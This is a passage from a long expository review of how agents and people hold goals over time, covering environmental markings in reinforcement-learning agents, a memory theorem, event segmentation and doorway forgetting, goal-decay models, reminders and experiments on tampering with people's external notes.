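| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
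| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

Agents that could see the shortest path and had 16 weights per action reached the goal more than three times as often as agents with 64 weights and no path. By the researchers' measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights per action.

The misleading path heads towards the goal and then veers off, yet the largest agents did as well with it as with the shortest path, so they can't simply have been following the line. Any distinctive marking probably helps an agent recognise where it is, if it sees enough of the grid. The smallest agents saw very little of the grid, and only the shortest path helped them much.

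The fading trail is the most natural case, because the agent produces it simply by moving. Each step adds a few pixels to the trail while others vanish at random, and at the settings used, about half of a mark is gone after 100 steps. The agent got no reward for following the trail. Agents with 256 weights and a trail did better than agents with 400 weights and no markings, which passes the test. But the agents without markings happened to do worse with 400 weights than with 256. Among agents with 256 weights, the trail's benefit is small enough to be chance. The benefit is clearer at 400 weights, so the trail seems to help, but the evidence that it replaces weights is weak. The result for landmarks relies on the same comparison.

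Martin and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks, which estimate values from pixels through layers of artificial neurons. These networks gained less from having the shortest path marked. Two-layer networks of 16 units reached the goal 3,734 times without the marked path and 4,191 times with it. Smaller networks with the misleading path never beat larger ones without markings, and the researchers could not get these networks to learn with the fading trail.

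"Capacity" in these experiments means the number of learnable parameters, not the length of a context window. Every agent chose its action from the current image alone. The best move depended only on which cell the agent was in, so an agent that recognised every cell would have had no use for its history. The path saved space in the weights, where the agent would otherwise have had to store which way to go from each place. The experiments did not vary how far back the agents could see, so they don't show whether a path can replace a longer context window. The theorem is closer to that question because it concerns histories.

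The theorem also requires certainty. If there is a 1% chance that someone else folded the page, the fold is no longer an artifact and the theorem doesn't apply. Martin and colleagues leave such weaker traces to future work. A trace can also be certain without being useful. Every journey on the grid starts from the same cell, so by definition the sight of any other cell is an artifact of the starting cell, whether or not there is a path. When there is no path, these artifacts don't help an agent find the goal.

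### When two situations look the same

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a result in the opposite direction, about what an agent must remember.

Suppose a traveller is walking to a tower. From a hilltop she sees a wall across the direct path, with a gate that is open on some days and shut on others. Later she comes to a fork where trees hide the wall. She should take the direct path if the gate is open and the long way round if it is shut. The fork looks the same in both cases, so she has to remember what she saw from the hilltop.

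The theorem puts a number on this. It assumes that in each of the two situations, any policy close enough to the best one reaches the fork with probability at least ρ, at step T or earlier. It also assumes that no action at the fork is good in both situations, and that a good action is worth at least Δ more than a bad one. A reward k steps away counts for only γᵏ of its value, where γ is the discount factor. Let ε be the most by which the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible in either situation. If

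ε < ½ ρ γᵀ Δ,

then the agent's memory at the fork must differ between the two situations. "Memory" here covers anything from the history that the policy can act on, so a few recent frames or a written note would count.

To see why, suppose that the agent reaches the fork at step t and takes a bad action there with probability p. This costs it at least ρ γᵗ Δ p in expected reward. The total shortfall is at most ε, so p can be no larger than

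η = ε / (ρ γᵗ Δ).

The traveller therefore takes the direct path with probability at least 1 − η₁ when the gate is open, and at most η₂ when it is shut. Since the fork looks the same, only her memory can account for the difference. Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap at all. Between the distributions of her memory in the two situations, it must be at least

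1 − η₁ − η₂.

Suppose she reaches the fork with probability 0.9, at step 50 in both situations, and the discount factor is 0.99. Suppose also that a wrong turn loses 1 unit of value, and that she falls short of the best possible by at most 0.05. Since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605, the threshold is ½ × 0.9 × 0.605 × 1, or about 0.27, and 0.05 is well below it. Each η is 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.605), or about 0.092, so the two distributions must differ by at least about 0.82. If the gate were equally likely to be open or shut, someone who could read only her memory could guess which it was correctly at least about 91% of the time.

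The result weakens as the task gets longer. If the fork comes at step 200, the threshold falls to 0.06 and the required difference to about 0.17. At step 300 the threshold is about 0.02, so the theorem no longer applies to a traveller who may fall short by 0.05. She needs her memory just as much as before, but a mistake that late barely affects the discounted total. For a mission of 90,000 steps, the theorem is useful only if the discount factor is extremely close to 1.

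Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small game in which a corridor leads to a junction with one arm going up and one going down. The agent knows which arm to go to, but in some episodes the game swaps the effects of "up" and "down" without telling it. An agent that always committed to one arm would succeed half the time. The agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, apparently because it had learned contradictory lessons at the junction and dithered there. An agent that saw a window of three steps, including its own actions, succeeded 88% of the time. An agent that was told about the swap always succeeded.

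The researchers also tried to predict from the agents' internal activity whether the game had swapped the controls. When an agent first reached the junction, their predictions were no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, the predictions were 97% to 100% accurate for the agents with memory that they tested, and 50% accurate for the agent without.

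Three steps of memory were enough because the agent could find out what it needed at the junction, and a wrong turn added only a couple of steps. But a traveller whose memory lasts a minute can walk an hour from a fork to a gate, find it shut, return to the fork and set off for the gate again. Lumine, which sometimes abandons its detours, may have the same difficulty.

### A mark at the fork

Suppose the traveller sees that the gate is shut and, on her return, scratches a cross in the ground at the fork. If she does this only after finding the gate shut, and nobody else makes crosses there, then the cross is an artifact of the shut gate. She can now forget the gate. The cross also makes the two situations look different, so the theorem of Yamin and colleagues doesn't require her to remember anything. She still needs a policy of taking the long way round when she sees the cross. The cross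 guarantees only that the gate was shut when she saw it, and someone may have opened it since.

If rain sometimes washes the cross away, an unmarked fork becomes ambiguous. Suppose she has no memory and takes the direct path whenever she sees no cross. If we treat the earlier numbers as exact and leave out her first walk to the gate, the cross must survive at least 91% of the time for her to stay within 0.05 of the best possible. So a mark can be useful without being perfectly reliable, but it has to be about as reliable as the memory it replaces.

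The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes an experiment that put sugar behind a U-shaped barrier, so that a slime mould heading straight for it would get trapped. The slime mould leaves a trail of slime as it moves and tends to avoid that trail, which helped it get out. When the researchers coated the whole surface with slime beforehand, it could no longer distinguish its own trail and was much less efficient. Some philosophers count the trail as part of the organism's cognition.

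In later experiments the trail also helped in open mazes and simple labyrinths, but not in complex ones with long dead ends. To leave a dead end, an organism had to go back over its own slime, which it tends to avoid. The slime marks where the organism has been, but not which paths are blocked.

It is unclear whether ants use scent to mark paths to avoid. One experiment suggested that Pharaoh's ants put a "no-entry" scent on branches that lead to no food, but Freas and colleagues report that later attempts to find this signal failed, and that ants may instead rely on their own memories of bad outcomes. Ants also seem to be poor at correcting a trail. When a marked trail leads to no reward, they don't lay more scent on the alternative. In another experiment, garden ants that were punished for choosing a scented branch learned to ignore the scent but not to avoid it, although they could learn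 to avoid other smells.

A trail that works for one ant can also fail another. Longhorn crazy ants carry large pieces of food together, guided by scent that their nestmates lay toward the nest. Researchers put a barrier in their way, with a slit wide enough for one ant but too narrow for the load. The carriers followed the trail to the slit, then left the trail and moved along the barrier until they got around it. The scent was the same for ants with or without a load, so the carriers probably relied on what they felt while carrying and on some memory of their recent movements.

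## How people keep a goal when one event ends and another begins

A person carrying a sofa through a house remembers much more than an ant does, including where the sofa is going and why. But people can use only a small part of what they know at any moment, and psychologists have studied what happens to that part when the situation changes.

### A small store for the task at hand

Working memory holds the small amount of information people are using for current thought and action. In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that it has three components. The phonological loop holds words and sounds, as when someone repeats a phone number under their breath. The visuospatial sketchpad holds images and positions, and the central executive directs attention. Baddeley later added an episodic buffer, which combines sights, sounds and knowledge from long-term memory into a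 single scene.

In 1956 George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind. Nelson Cowan later argued that the limit is about four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Grouping lets people hold much more, because a single item can contain as much as their knowledge allows them to combine. A beginner has to remember to chop the onion, soften it in oil and add the garlic, while an experienced cook can remember all three steps as "make the base".

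A goal has to share a person's attention with everything else he is thinking about. A cook making soup may also be watching the lentils and answering a question from the next room. He can't keep the soup in mind for an hour without a break, so he needs a way to recall the goal after he has stopped thinking about it.

### How one event gives way to the next

*Event Perception* (Zacks, Speer and colleagues, 2007) proposed event segmentation theory to explain how people divide continuous activity into separate events. The theory assumes that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to perceive, guided by an event model, a working-memory representation of what is happening now.

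In the theory's example, an onlooker watches a man wash dishes. While the man scrapes one plate after another, the onlooker can easily predict what he will do next. After the last plate, the scraping stops and the onlooker's predictions get worse. The theory holds that this rise in prediction error resets the event model and briefly opens a gate that lets new sensory information into it. The new model also draws on event schemata, which are long-term knowledge of how such activities usually go. Once predictions improve, the gate closes, which keeps the model stable when something blocks the view or distracts the onlooker. The onlooker perceives the brief period of change as an event boundary.

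Zacks and colleagues think that people reset their mental models of events on several timescales at once, from a few seconds to tens of minutes. When an onlooker watches a man wash up, his finishing one plate causes a small, brief rise in the onlooker's prediction error, which resets only a short-term model. His finishing the washing-up causes a larger and longer rise, which resets a longer-term model. The onlooker can therefore stop expecting the man to scrape plates and still expect him to wash them.

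An event model describes the state of the world rather than a goal, although the onlooker's guess about the man's goal helps predict what he will do. Zacks and colleagues contrast event models with theories of the prefrontal cortex in which the brain keeps a stable representation of a goal and the means to achieve it. Applying event models to someone's own goals therefore extends the theory.

Part of the mechanism works in a computer simulation. Reynolds, Zacks and Braver trained a neural network to predict the movements of 18 points on the body of an actor performing simple actions, such as jumping jacks, in random order. The network's errors were larger when the actor changed from one action to the next than in the middle of an action. The network used these errors to open a gate and update a stored representation. This representation came to distinguish the actions without any labels and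 improved the network's predictions. The simulation makes the mechanism plausible, but the brain could work differently.

To find out where people perceive boundaries, researchers show them films and ask them to mark when one event ends and another begins. Zacks, Kurby and colleagues (2011) report that people find this easy and that their judgments are consistent with other viewers' and with their own. Lamont and Bilkey (2026), in *The effect of spatial boundaries on memory in a virtual environment*, mention a study in which viewers' boundaries remained consistent when researchers tested them again a year later. But we can't tell from this agreement what causes the boundaries, because viewers could all be responding to a change of place, whether or not they failed to predict it.

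Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025), in *Prediction error is out of context*, argue that how people divide their memories depends more on a stable context than on prediction error. In their example, a walk that starts on a beach and continues into a city feels continuous at the time, but people will probably remember it as two events. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* treats the question of which signals trigger an update as still open.

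Boundaries can also help memory. According to *How the brain segments experience*, people often remember information better if they encountered it near a boundary, perhaps because they pay more attention to their surroundings then.

### Walking through doorways

Many people have walked into a room and forgotten why. To test how doorways affect memory, Radvansky and Copeland had people move through a series of virtual rooms (*Walking through doorways causes forgetting*, 2006). At each table, people put down one coloured shape, picked up another and carried it to the next table, which was the same distance away whether it was across the same large room or through a doorway.

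On the way, with both objects out of sight, people sometimes saw a name such as "red cube" and had to say whether it was one of the two objects they had just handled. The wrong names combined one object's color with the other's shape, so someone who had put down a yellow cone and picked up a blue wedge might see "yellow wedge". People made more errors and answered more slowly if they had just gone through a doorway.

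*Walking through doorways causes forgetting: Further explorations* (Radvansky, Krawietz and Tamplin, 2011) reports three more experiments. In the first, 55 people did a similar task on smaller screens. In the second, 60 people packed six coloured blocks into a box in a real room, closed the lid and carried the box to another table. After two minutes of sums, they answered questions about the blocks. The third used virtual rooms again, with 48 people, and added two longer routes.

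| Experiment | Route before the test | Rejected a correct name | Accepted a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small screens | Across one room | 12% | 7% |
| | Into a new room | 19% | 22% |
| Real rooms | Across one room | 23% | 18% |
| | Into a new room | 28% | 21% |
| Longer routes | Across one room | 11% | 7% |
| | Into a new room | 14% | 12% |
| | Into a new room and back | 16% | 14% |
| | Through a new room into another | 20% | 17% |

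People often remember something better in the place where they learned it, and the route back to the first room tested whether this explained the forgetting. Returning didn't help. People who returned made about as many errors as those who had entered one new room, and fewer than those who went on into another new room. Radvansky and colleagues concluded that forgetting depends on how many different rooms a person has been in. On their account, carrying an object into another room creates a second event model that contains it, and the two models compete when the person tries to remember the object.

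There was not much forgetting for a return to undo, though. In that experiment, passing through a single doorway raised error rates by only three to five percentage points, and neither increase was statistically reliable by itself, so a small benefit from going back would have been easy to miss.

These experiments also tested memory for objects, not for goals. In the virtual rooms, the next door didn't open until people had swapped one object for the other, so the environment kept them on task. Someone who has forgotten why they went into the kitchen has lost an intention, and might still get it back by returning to the room where they formed it.

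### When doorways made no difference

*Doorways do not always cause forgetting* (McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues, 2021) reported four experiments that found much less forgetting. In the first, 29 people wore virtual-reality headsets while software moved them through identical-looking rooms. They recognised the object they were carrying 95.5% of the time after a doorway and 94.8% of the time without one. Scores this high make an effect hard to detect, but the lower-scoring half showed no reliable effect either.

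In the second experiment, 45 people did the same task while counting backwards, usually in sixes or sevens. Doorways still did not reliably change how often people recognised the correct names. But people accepted 38% of the wrong names after a doorway and 30% without one. Of the 45 people, 33 did worse on these names after a doorway and 9 did better.

The other two experiments used a real corridor, divided into sections by curtains on half of the trials. People memorised the positions of 16 butterfly photographs, then counted backwards while they either watched a video of a walk along the corridor or took the walk themselves. Afterwards they placed an average of 36% of the photographs correctly in the video experiment and 40% in the walking experiment. The curtains changed these scores by less than half a percentage point, although most people thought they had made the task harder.

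McFadyen and colleagues suggest that doorways interfere with memory when working memory is already full. Their first two experiments fit this idea, but tested different groups. Memory load can't be the whole explanation, because the corridor experiments also filled working memory and showed no effect, while Radvansky and colleagues had found an effect without asking people to count. In the earlier virtual experiments, people steered themselves and some rooms had different walls, which may have made the boundaries more noticeable.

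The two teams' results agree most closely on the wrong names. In the small-screen experiment, doorways raised errors on these names from 7% to 22%, a bigger increase than for correct names. Someone who accepts "yellow wedge" may well remember yellow and a wedge, but has lost track of which colour went with which shape. This resembles what Arjmandi calls binding drift in agents, where an intention survives but no longer matches its object.

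The evidence since then is also mixed. Lamont and Bilkey cite four earlier studies that used headsets. Two found little or no effect of doorways, and two found an effect of doorways or other boundaries. In their own experiment, 90 people explored five virtual rooms with two objects in each and later answered questions about the order of the objects. Those who explored without interruption were right 8.2 percentage points more often about two objects in the same room than about two in neighbouring rooms. This difference was borderline significant (p = 0.050).

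The other participants had to stop for 25 seconds to do an unrelated task, either at each doorway or in the middle of each room. In one version of the task, they had to remember a sequence of positions. When this version came in the middle of a room, they scored 32 points lower than uninterrupted participants on memory for the order of objects within a room, again at p = 0.050. The same task at a doorway caused no clear harm. Lamont and Bilkey think an interruption in the middle of a room may split one event into two, while one at a doorway falls where people would have divided the events anyway.

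### How a goal fades and comes back

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, studied goals directly. Many earlier theories assumed that the mind keeps goals in a stack, like plates, so that when a person finishes the top one, the next is waiting in perfect condition. Altmann and Trafton argue that a goal is an ordinary memory and fades like any other. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active one directs behaviour. Their formula for the activation m is

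m = ln(n / √T),

where n is how many times the person has retrieved the goal and T is the time since they formed it. Random noise comes on top, so a weaker goal sometimes wins. Rehearsing a goal means retrieving it over and over, which increases n quickly enough to raise the activation. Once the person turns to something else, n hardly grows while T continues to increase, and the activation falls.

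Suppose the cook decides to salt the soup and rehearses this for a second and a half. In the model, one retrieval takes a tenth of a second, and Altmann and Trafton's worked figures make sense if T is in the same unit. He therefore retrieves the goal 15 times, and its activation at the end of the rehearsal is

ln(15 / √15) ≈ 1.35.

When the goal is 30 seconds old, T is 300 and the activation has fallen to

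ln(15 / √300) ≈ −0.14.

Altmann and Trafton set the threshold for retrieving a memory at zero. A goal's activation falls to zero when √T equals n, where T is the goal's age in tenths of a second and n is the number of times it has been retrieved. At ten retrievals per second, a goal rehearsed for 1.5 seconds lasts 22.5 seconds. Doubling the rehearsal makes a goal last four times as long, so it would last 90 seconds after three seconds of rehearsal, but only 2.5 seconds after half a second.

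If the cook rehearses a goal for too long, it will still be active when he needs to think about the next one, and may interfere. Altmann and Trafton used their model to estimate how long people should rehearse each goal in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a pile of disks between pegs and have to plan several moves ahead. A new goal arises about every seven seconds, and the best rehearsal time in the model is one to two seconds per goal. People took about 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that required planning, which is enough for that rehearsal and some time to work out the next goal. This is only a rough test of the model.

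Suppose the phone then rings, and the cook rehearses the goal of answering it for a second and a half too. When this new goal is two seconds old, its activation is ln(15 / √20), or about 1.21. If the activation of the salting goal is −0.14 by then, that goal needs a boost of more than 1.35 to direct his behaviour again. In the model, only a cue can reliably provide such a boost. Seeing the salt might be enough, but only if he connected the salt with his goal before he left. Altmann and Trafton therefore think the seconds between the first ring and picking up the phone are valuable, because he can use them to look at the salt and think about what he was going to do with it.

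Their model may also explain why people leave the original in the photocopier. The goal of getting copies reminds people of the steps towards it, but once they have the copies, the goal is complete and no longer reminds them to remove the original. People usually remember anyway, perhaps because long practice has made each step a cue for the next.

Later experiments partly support the model. According to *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people resume a task more slowly and make more errors after long interruptions than after short ones, as one would expect if goals fade. But *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* reports that people with greater working-memory capacity were more accurate after an interruption but no faster to resume, although the model predicts that they would also be faster.

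### Knowing a rule without following it

People can also fail to act on a goal that they still remember. In 1996 John Duncan and colleagues described goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but makes no attempt to follow it. *Binet's Error* describes their test, in which pairs of letters and digits appear in quick succession. People have to read out only the letters on one side and switch sides if a certain cue appears. The researchers check that everyone understands and remembers these instructions, yet some people carry on as if the cue had never appeared.

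*Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* calls goal neglect a characteristic failure of patients with major frontal lobe damage. Duncan's team first designed their test for goal neglect for such patients, but they found the same failure in people from the general population, as *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* explains.

*The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* summarises a later proposal by Duncan and colleagues that people turn their instructions into a "task model", which has to keep everything relevant accessible while they work. The task model has limited capacity, so when the instructions get more complex, some of them drop out or get too little weight. This happens especially to people who do worse on tests of solving unfamiliar problems. They can still recite the neglected instruction before and after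 the task.

So asking someone what their goal is doesn't show that the goal is guiding what they do. The versions of Lumine that wandered off with "Complete the main storyline mission" still in view behaved somewhat similarly. But that instruction was broad, whereas Duncan's rules were specific, so Lumine may have failed to work out the next step rather than neglected a rule.

### How far the comparison with Lumine goes

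When the situation changes, Lumine writes a new thought and clears its recent screenshots, which resembles the reset of an event model. Between these moments, the thought stays the same while the screenshots change, much as an event model stays stable while sensory input varies. Lumine sometimes writes a new thought because the previous one no longer applies, and event segmentation theory predicts a reset at a similar point.

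The trigger is different, however. Lumine learned when to write a thought by imitating people, and it doesn't predict the next screenshot and measure its error. In the theory, the reset makes room for new information from the senses. Lumine writes its new note while the old note and screenshots are still in view, and only then clears them, so it can carry forward a goal or a mistake.

People are thought to have event models on several timescales. For example, a person who finishes scraping the plates is still washing up. Lumine has only one note, which it overwrites when it finishes an errand. HiSTEVE is closer to people in this respect because it stores its overall objective separately.

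People also forget much less completely than Lumine does. In the small-screen experiment their error rate was about 20%, but it would have been around 50% if a doorway had erased their memory of the objects and left them guessing. In Altmann and Trafton's model, a goal loses activation gradually, while the text in Lumine's slot stays equally legible until it disappears. The gradual decline is useful because it makes people reconsider what they are doing instead of persisting for too long. Lumine's software has a similar effect when it forces a new thought after 20 seconds.

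Most importantly, people have long-term memory. The cook may stop thinking about the salt when the phone rings, but seeing the salt again can remind him what he meant to do. A marker on the screen can help Lumine work out a sensible new goal, but it can't restore a thought that Lumine has overwritten.

*Human-inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (2024) presents EM-LLM, a memory system for language models. It divides text into events, initially at tokens with high surprise, which are tokens that the model gave a low probability. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 gives 6.9. EM-LLM keeps earlier events and can retrieve them to use with the recent text, which makes its memory more like a person's than Lumine's is.

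The researchers compared EM-LLM's events with those that people perceive and found that surprise could stand in for human judgments of event boundaries at several levels of detail. The event structure in the model's attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier text it uses, also correlated strongly with the events that people perceived. These measurements concern where events begin and end, so they don't show whether an agent with such a memory would keep its goals better. Surprise can also occur without a change of goal, as when a cook drops a plate while making soup and carries on.

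## How people use reminders and notes to hold intentions

A cook who has to salt the soup in twenty minutes can't rehearse that goal the whole time. In Altmann and Trafton's model, the goal fades until a cue revives it. The cook can hope to notice the salt by chance, or he can create a cue by putting the salt on the pot's lid.

### Remembering to do something later

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something in the future. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) cites diary studies in which 50–70% of everyday memory failures were failures of prospective memory, rather than failures to remember a fact or a name. Some intentions depend on an event cue, something the person will come across ("add the salt when the lentils are soft"), and others on a time cue ("take the bread out at half past six").

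Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel developed the standard laboratory test of how people remember intentions. People work on another task, usually deciding whether strings of letters are real words. They also have to remember, without a reminder, to press a special key when an animal word such as "tiger" appears, or at a particular time. According to *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory in a computerized household chores task* (2026), people typically do worse with time cues than with event cues in tests of this kind. The usual explanation is that nothing external prompts them when the time comes, so they have to keep checking the clock.

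That study found the reverse in its own simulated chores, where people did worse with event cues. *Incentives and practice improve prospective memory performance in older adults* (2025) describes the current view that difficulty depends more on the details of the task than on the type of cue. For example, an event cue such as lentils turning soft works poorly if the cook has no other reason to look into the pot.

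### Moving the intention into the world

Intention offloading means setting up an external cue or note so that one doesn't have to remember to do something. It is a form of cognitive offloading, which Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined in 2016 as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Writing a shopping list and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture are both examples of cognitive offloading.

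*Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) reports four online experiments on how people use reminders, with 1,196 participants. Participants had to drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in numerical order. Before starting, they read an instruction such as "drag number 3 to the top instead". They could try to remember this while moving circles 1 and 2, or they could immediately move circle 3 next to the top edge and leave it there, so that its position would remind them when they got to it. In Martin and colleagues' terms, the circle is an artifact of the instruction if people put it there for no other reason.

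People set more reminders when they had three special circles to remember instead of one, and when arithmetic questions interrupted them. They also made more mistakes in these conditions when they had no reminders. The task lasts only seconds, but performance on it weakly predicted whether people remembered, up to a week later, to visit a web page for a small payment, and it was a better predictor than the more traditional tests.

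In a harder version of the task, people typically carry out 50–60% of their intentions from memory and 90–100% with reminders. Gilbert and his colleagues used this version to find out whether people set reminders only when it pays. On each trial, a person could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each intention carried out, or use reminders and earn a smaller number, r. Let M be the person's accuracy from memory and R their accuracy with reminders. Reminders earn more on average if

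r × R > 10 × M.

Someone who earns 10 points for each intention fulfilled from memory, with 55% accuracy, averages 5.5 points per intention. If reminders raise accuracy to 100%, they are worth using only when each intention fulfilled with them earns more than 5.5 points. Using them at 4 points gives up an average of 1.5 points per intention. In every study that Gilbert and colleagues review, people on average chose reminders more often than this rule recommends.

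People set extra reminders partly because they tend to underestimate their prospective memory. In one experiment, people's confidence in their memory did not correlate with their accuracy, but it still predicted how many reminders they set. People may also want to avoid the effort of remembering, which the points don't measure, so the extra reminders aren't necessarily a mistake.

*Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions* (Tsai and Gilbert, 2025) extended this work to time cues. People had to press a key after 10, 20 or 30 seconds while doing a demanding memory task. Reminders improved their accuracy, and people used reminders more for longer delays. They used reminders less when a clock was always visible than when they had to press a button to see it. Here too, people's beliefs about needing reminders influenced their use more than the actual need did.

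### Finding one's place after an interruption

A reminder can also help someone return to an unfinished task. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, had 96 students plan missions for simulated tanks and interrupted them with a 30- to 45-second radar task. The students usually took 1.9 seconds between actions, but their first action after an interruption took 3.8 seconds. When a warning came eight seconds before the interruption, students who could still see the tank display resumed faster than those whose screen went blank, but with two or four seconds of warning, seeing the display made no difference. Preparing a cue therefore seems to take several seconds, at least in a complicated task.

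Trafton, Altmann and Brock (2005), in *Huh, what was I doing?*, used the same two tasks but provided the cue afterwards. When the tank display came back, one group of students saw a red arrow pointing to the last thing they had clicked. A second group found the mouse cursor where they had left it, and a third found it in the corner of the screen. The group with the arrow resumed fastest. Leaving the cursor in its old place helped no more than giving no cue, although it marked the same spot as the arrow. Trafton and colleagues suggest that people see a cursor as a tool for clicking, not as a sign of what they did last.

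*Snookered by an interruption?* (Jones, Gould and Cox, 2012) compared two reminders in a simulated pharmacy, where students filled in the parts of a prescription in a fixed order. One was an arrow to the last step completed, which left students to work out the next one, and the other was an arrow to the next step. After an interruption of 45 seconds of arithmetic, students without an arrow made an error in 47% of cases. The rate was 5% with an arrow to the last step and 1% with an arrow to the next. The difference between the two arrows could easily be chance, since each group had only about a dozen people. In a fixed routine, knowing the last step is nearly as good as knowing the next, but it would help less in a task where several next steps are reasonable.

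A cue can also do harm if it changes while the person is away. In the experiments in *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption*, people had to stop partway through a puzzle. They resumed more easily if they had been able to prepare using what they could see, but resuming was harder when those visual cues changed during the interruption.

### When the note is missing or wrong

People remember less of what they have written down if they expect to have their notes later. In *Cognitive offloading increases false recall*, Lu, Kelly and Risko tested what people remember when they then have to do without those notes. In three experiments, people studied and wrote down lists of words that were all strongly associated with a word not on the list, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" for "sleep". When people expected to have their lists during recall, they were more likely to "remember" the missing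 word. They may have remembered the theme of the list but lost track of the words on it. Someone who loses a to-do list may similarly remember roughly what it was for and fill in plausible items.

Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, let people keep their notes but secretly changed them. Students heard about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into a text file. The researcher turned off the screen while they counted backwards in sevens for 30 seconds, then turned it back on. The students could use the file to write down the words they had heard, and they rated how sure they were of each one. The first three trials involved no tampering. On the fourth, while the students counted, the researcher added a word to the file, either at the start of the list or in the middle.

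All 72 students in the first experiment copied out the planted word, but some then gave it a confidence of 0%. These students may have thought they were supposed to write down whatever was in the file. Copying the word was therefore weak evidence of belief, so the table counts only people who put their confidence at 50% or more or, in the third experiment, said they had "probably" or "definitely" heard the word. The second and third experiments also included a surprise test without the file.

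| Experiment | Position of planted word | People | Accepted it with the file open | Accepted it later without the file | Picked it out when told a word might have been added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 36 | 47% | Not tested | 53% |
| 1 | Middle | 36 | 86% | Not tested | 28% |
| 2 | Middle | 40 | 53% | 60% | 28% |
| 3 | Start | 60 | 77% | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | Middle | 60 | 78% | 45% | 18% |

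Few people noticed the change. When researchers asked whether anything about the first experiment had stood out, 19% of those with a word planted at the start of the list clearly described the tampering, compared with none of those with a word planted in the middle. In the third experiment, only 5% showed any knowledge of the tampering, even when asked specifically about the last list.

Many people also later remembered the planted word as one they had heard. In the surprise test of the second experiment, they accepted it about as often as words they had really heard (60% and 66%), but accepted only 2.5% of entirely new words. The gap was wider in the third experiment, at roughly 48% for planted words and 70% for words they had heard. People who accepted a planted word while the file was open also tended to take longer over it than others took over a genuine word in the same position. The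 planted word may have seemed slightly off to them, but not enough to make them doubt the file.

Putting the word at the start of the list made people more suspicious in the first experiment but had no clear effect in the third. Doubts about the store seem to protect people better. In *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Store Reduces Susceptibility to External Store Manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and Risko found that people were less susceptible to manipulation of the store when they thought it was less reliable.

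It was reasonable for the students to trust the file. They had typed it themselves less than a minute earlier, and it had been right three times. People also know that they forget things they have written down, so an unfamiliar entry is not much of a warning. Suppose that someone has planted 1 entry in 1,000. A planted entry is entirely new to the owner on first reading, and in the surprise test of the second experiment, people failed to recognise 97.5% of entirely new words and 34% of genuine ones. If the owner does equally well, the probability that an unfamiliar entry is a plant is

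(0.001 × 0.975) / (0.001 × 0.975 + 0.999 × 0.34) ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 350. If the owner remembered the list well enough to recognise 95% of the genuine entries, it would be about 1 in 50. So the more completely people hand their memory over to a note, the less able they are to tell when someone has changed it.

### Otto's notebook

A note that someone consults all the time may be part of their memory, rather than just an aid to it. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

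Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide what she did. Clark and Chalmers argue that the information in Otto's notebook was just as ready to guide him, so he had the same belief before he looked. In their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and it can play that role outside the head.

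Clark and Chalmers think it is pointless to say that before Otto looked up the address, he believed only that it was in his notebook. One could equally say that Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, since Otto uses his notebook as automatically as she uses her memory.

Clark and Chalmers don't think every note is part of someone's mind. They count Otto's notebook because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he reads there. A fourth feature is that Otto consciously accepted each piece of information in the past and wrote it down for that reason. They are less sure that this one is necessary, since a person might acquire a belief through memory tampering. They also ask whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has put in his notebook, but they don't give a definite answer.

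In *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind* (2004), Kim Sterelny bases an objection on this kind of tampering, and Clark discusses it in *Memento's Revenge*. The parts of a body generally work together, and evolution has favoured reliable signals between them. Otto's notebook, however, is in a space he shares with other people, some of whom may want to deceive him. People take precautions with information from that space, such as checking whether it fits with what they already know. If Otto has to check his notebook like this, he isn't using it the way Inga uses her memory.

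Clark answers that people often don't check. Film viewers, for example, can miss large changes to a scene. He thinks this is because people treat the visible world as a stable memory store, which saves effort and is safe enough when sabotage is rare. Otto can treat his notebook the same way. If he noticed that someone was changing it and grew wary, it would stop being part of his mind. Clark adds that a psychologist can plant false memories in a brain too. Parsell (2006) replies instead that precautions need not add mental work, because people can offload those as well. Otto might, for instance, keep the notebook in a locked bag.

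Clark's reply defends the claim about minds well, but it doesn't make Otto any safer. On his account, the notebook is most clearly part of Otto's mind when Otto is least on guard, which is also when tampering is most likely to succeed. The students' files were in a similar position. They were open on the screen and easy to read, and most students in the third experiment accepted the planted word. That word lacked only the fourth feature, because the students had never heard it or chosen to write it down. If a forger can copy the owner's writing, the owner can't tell from reading an entry whether it has that feature.

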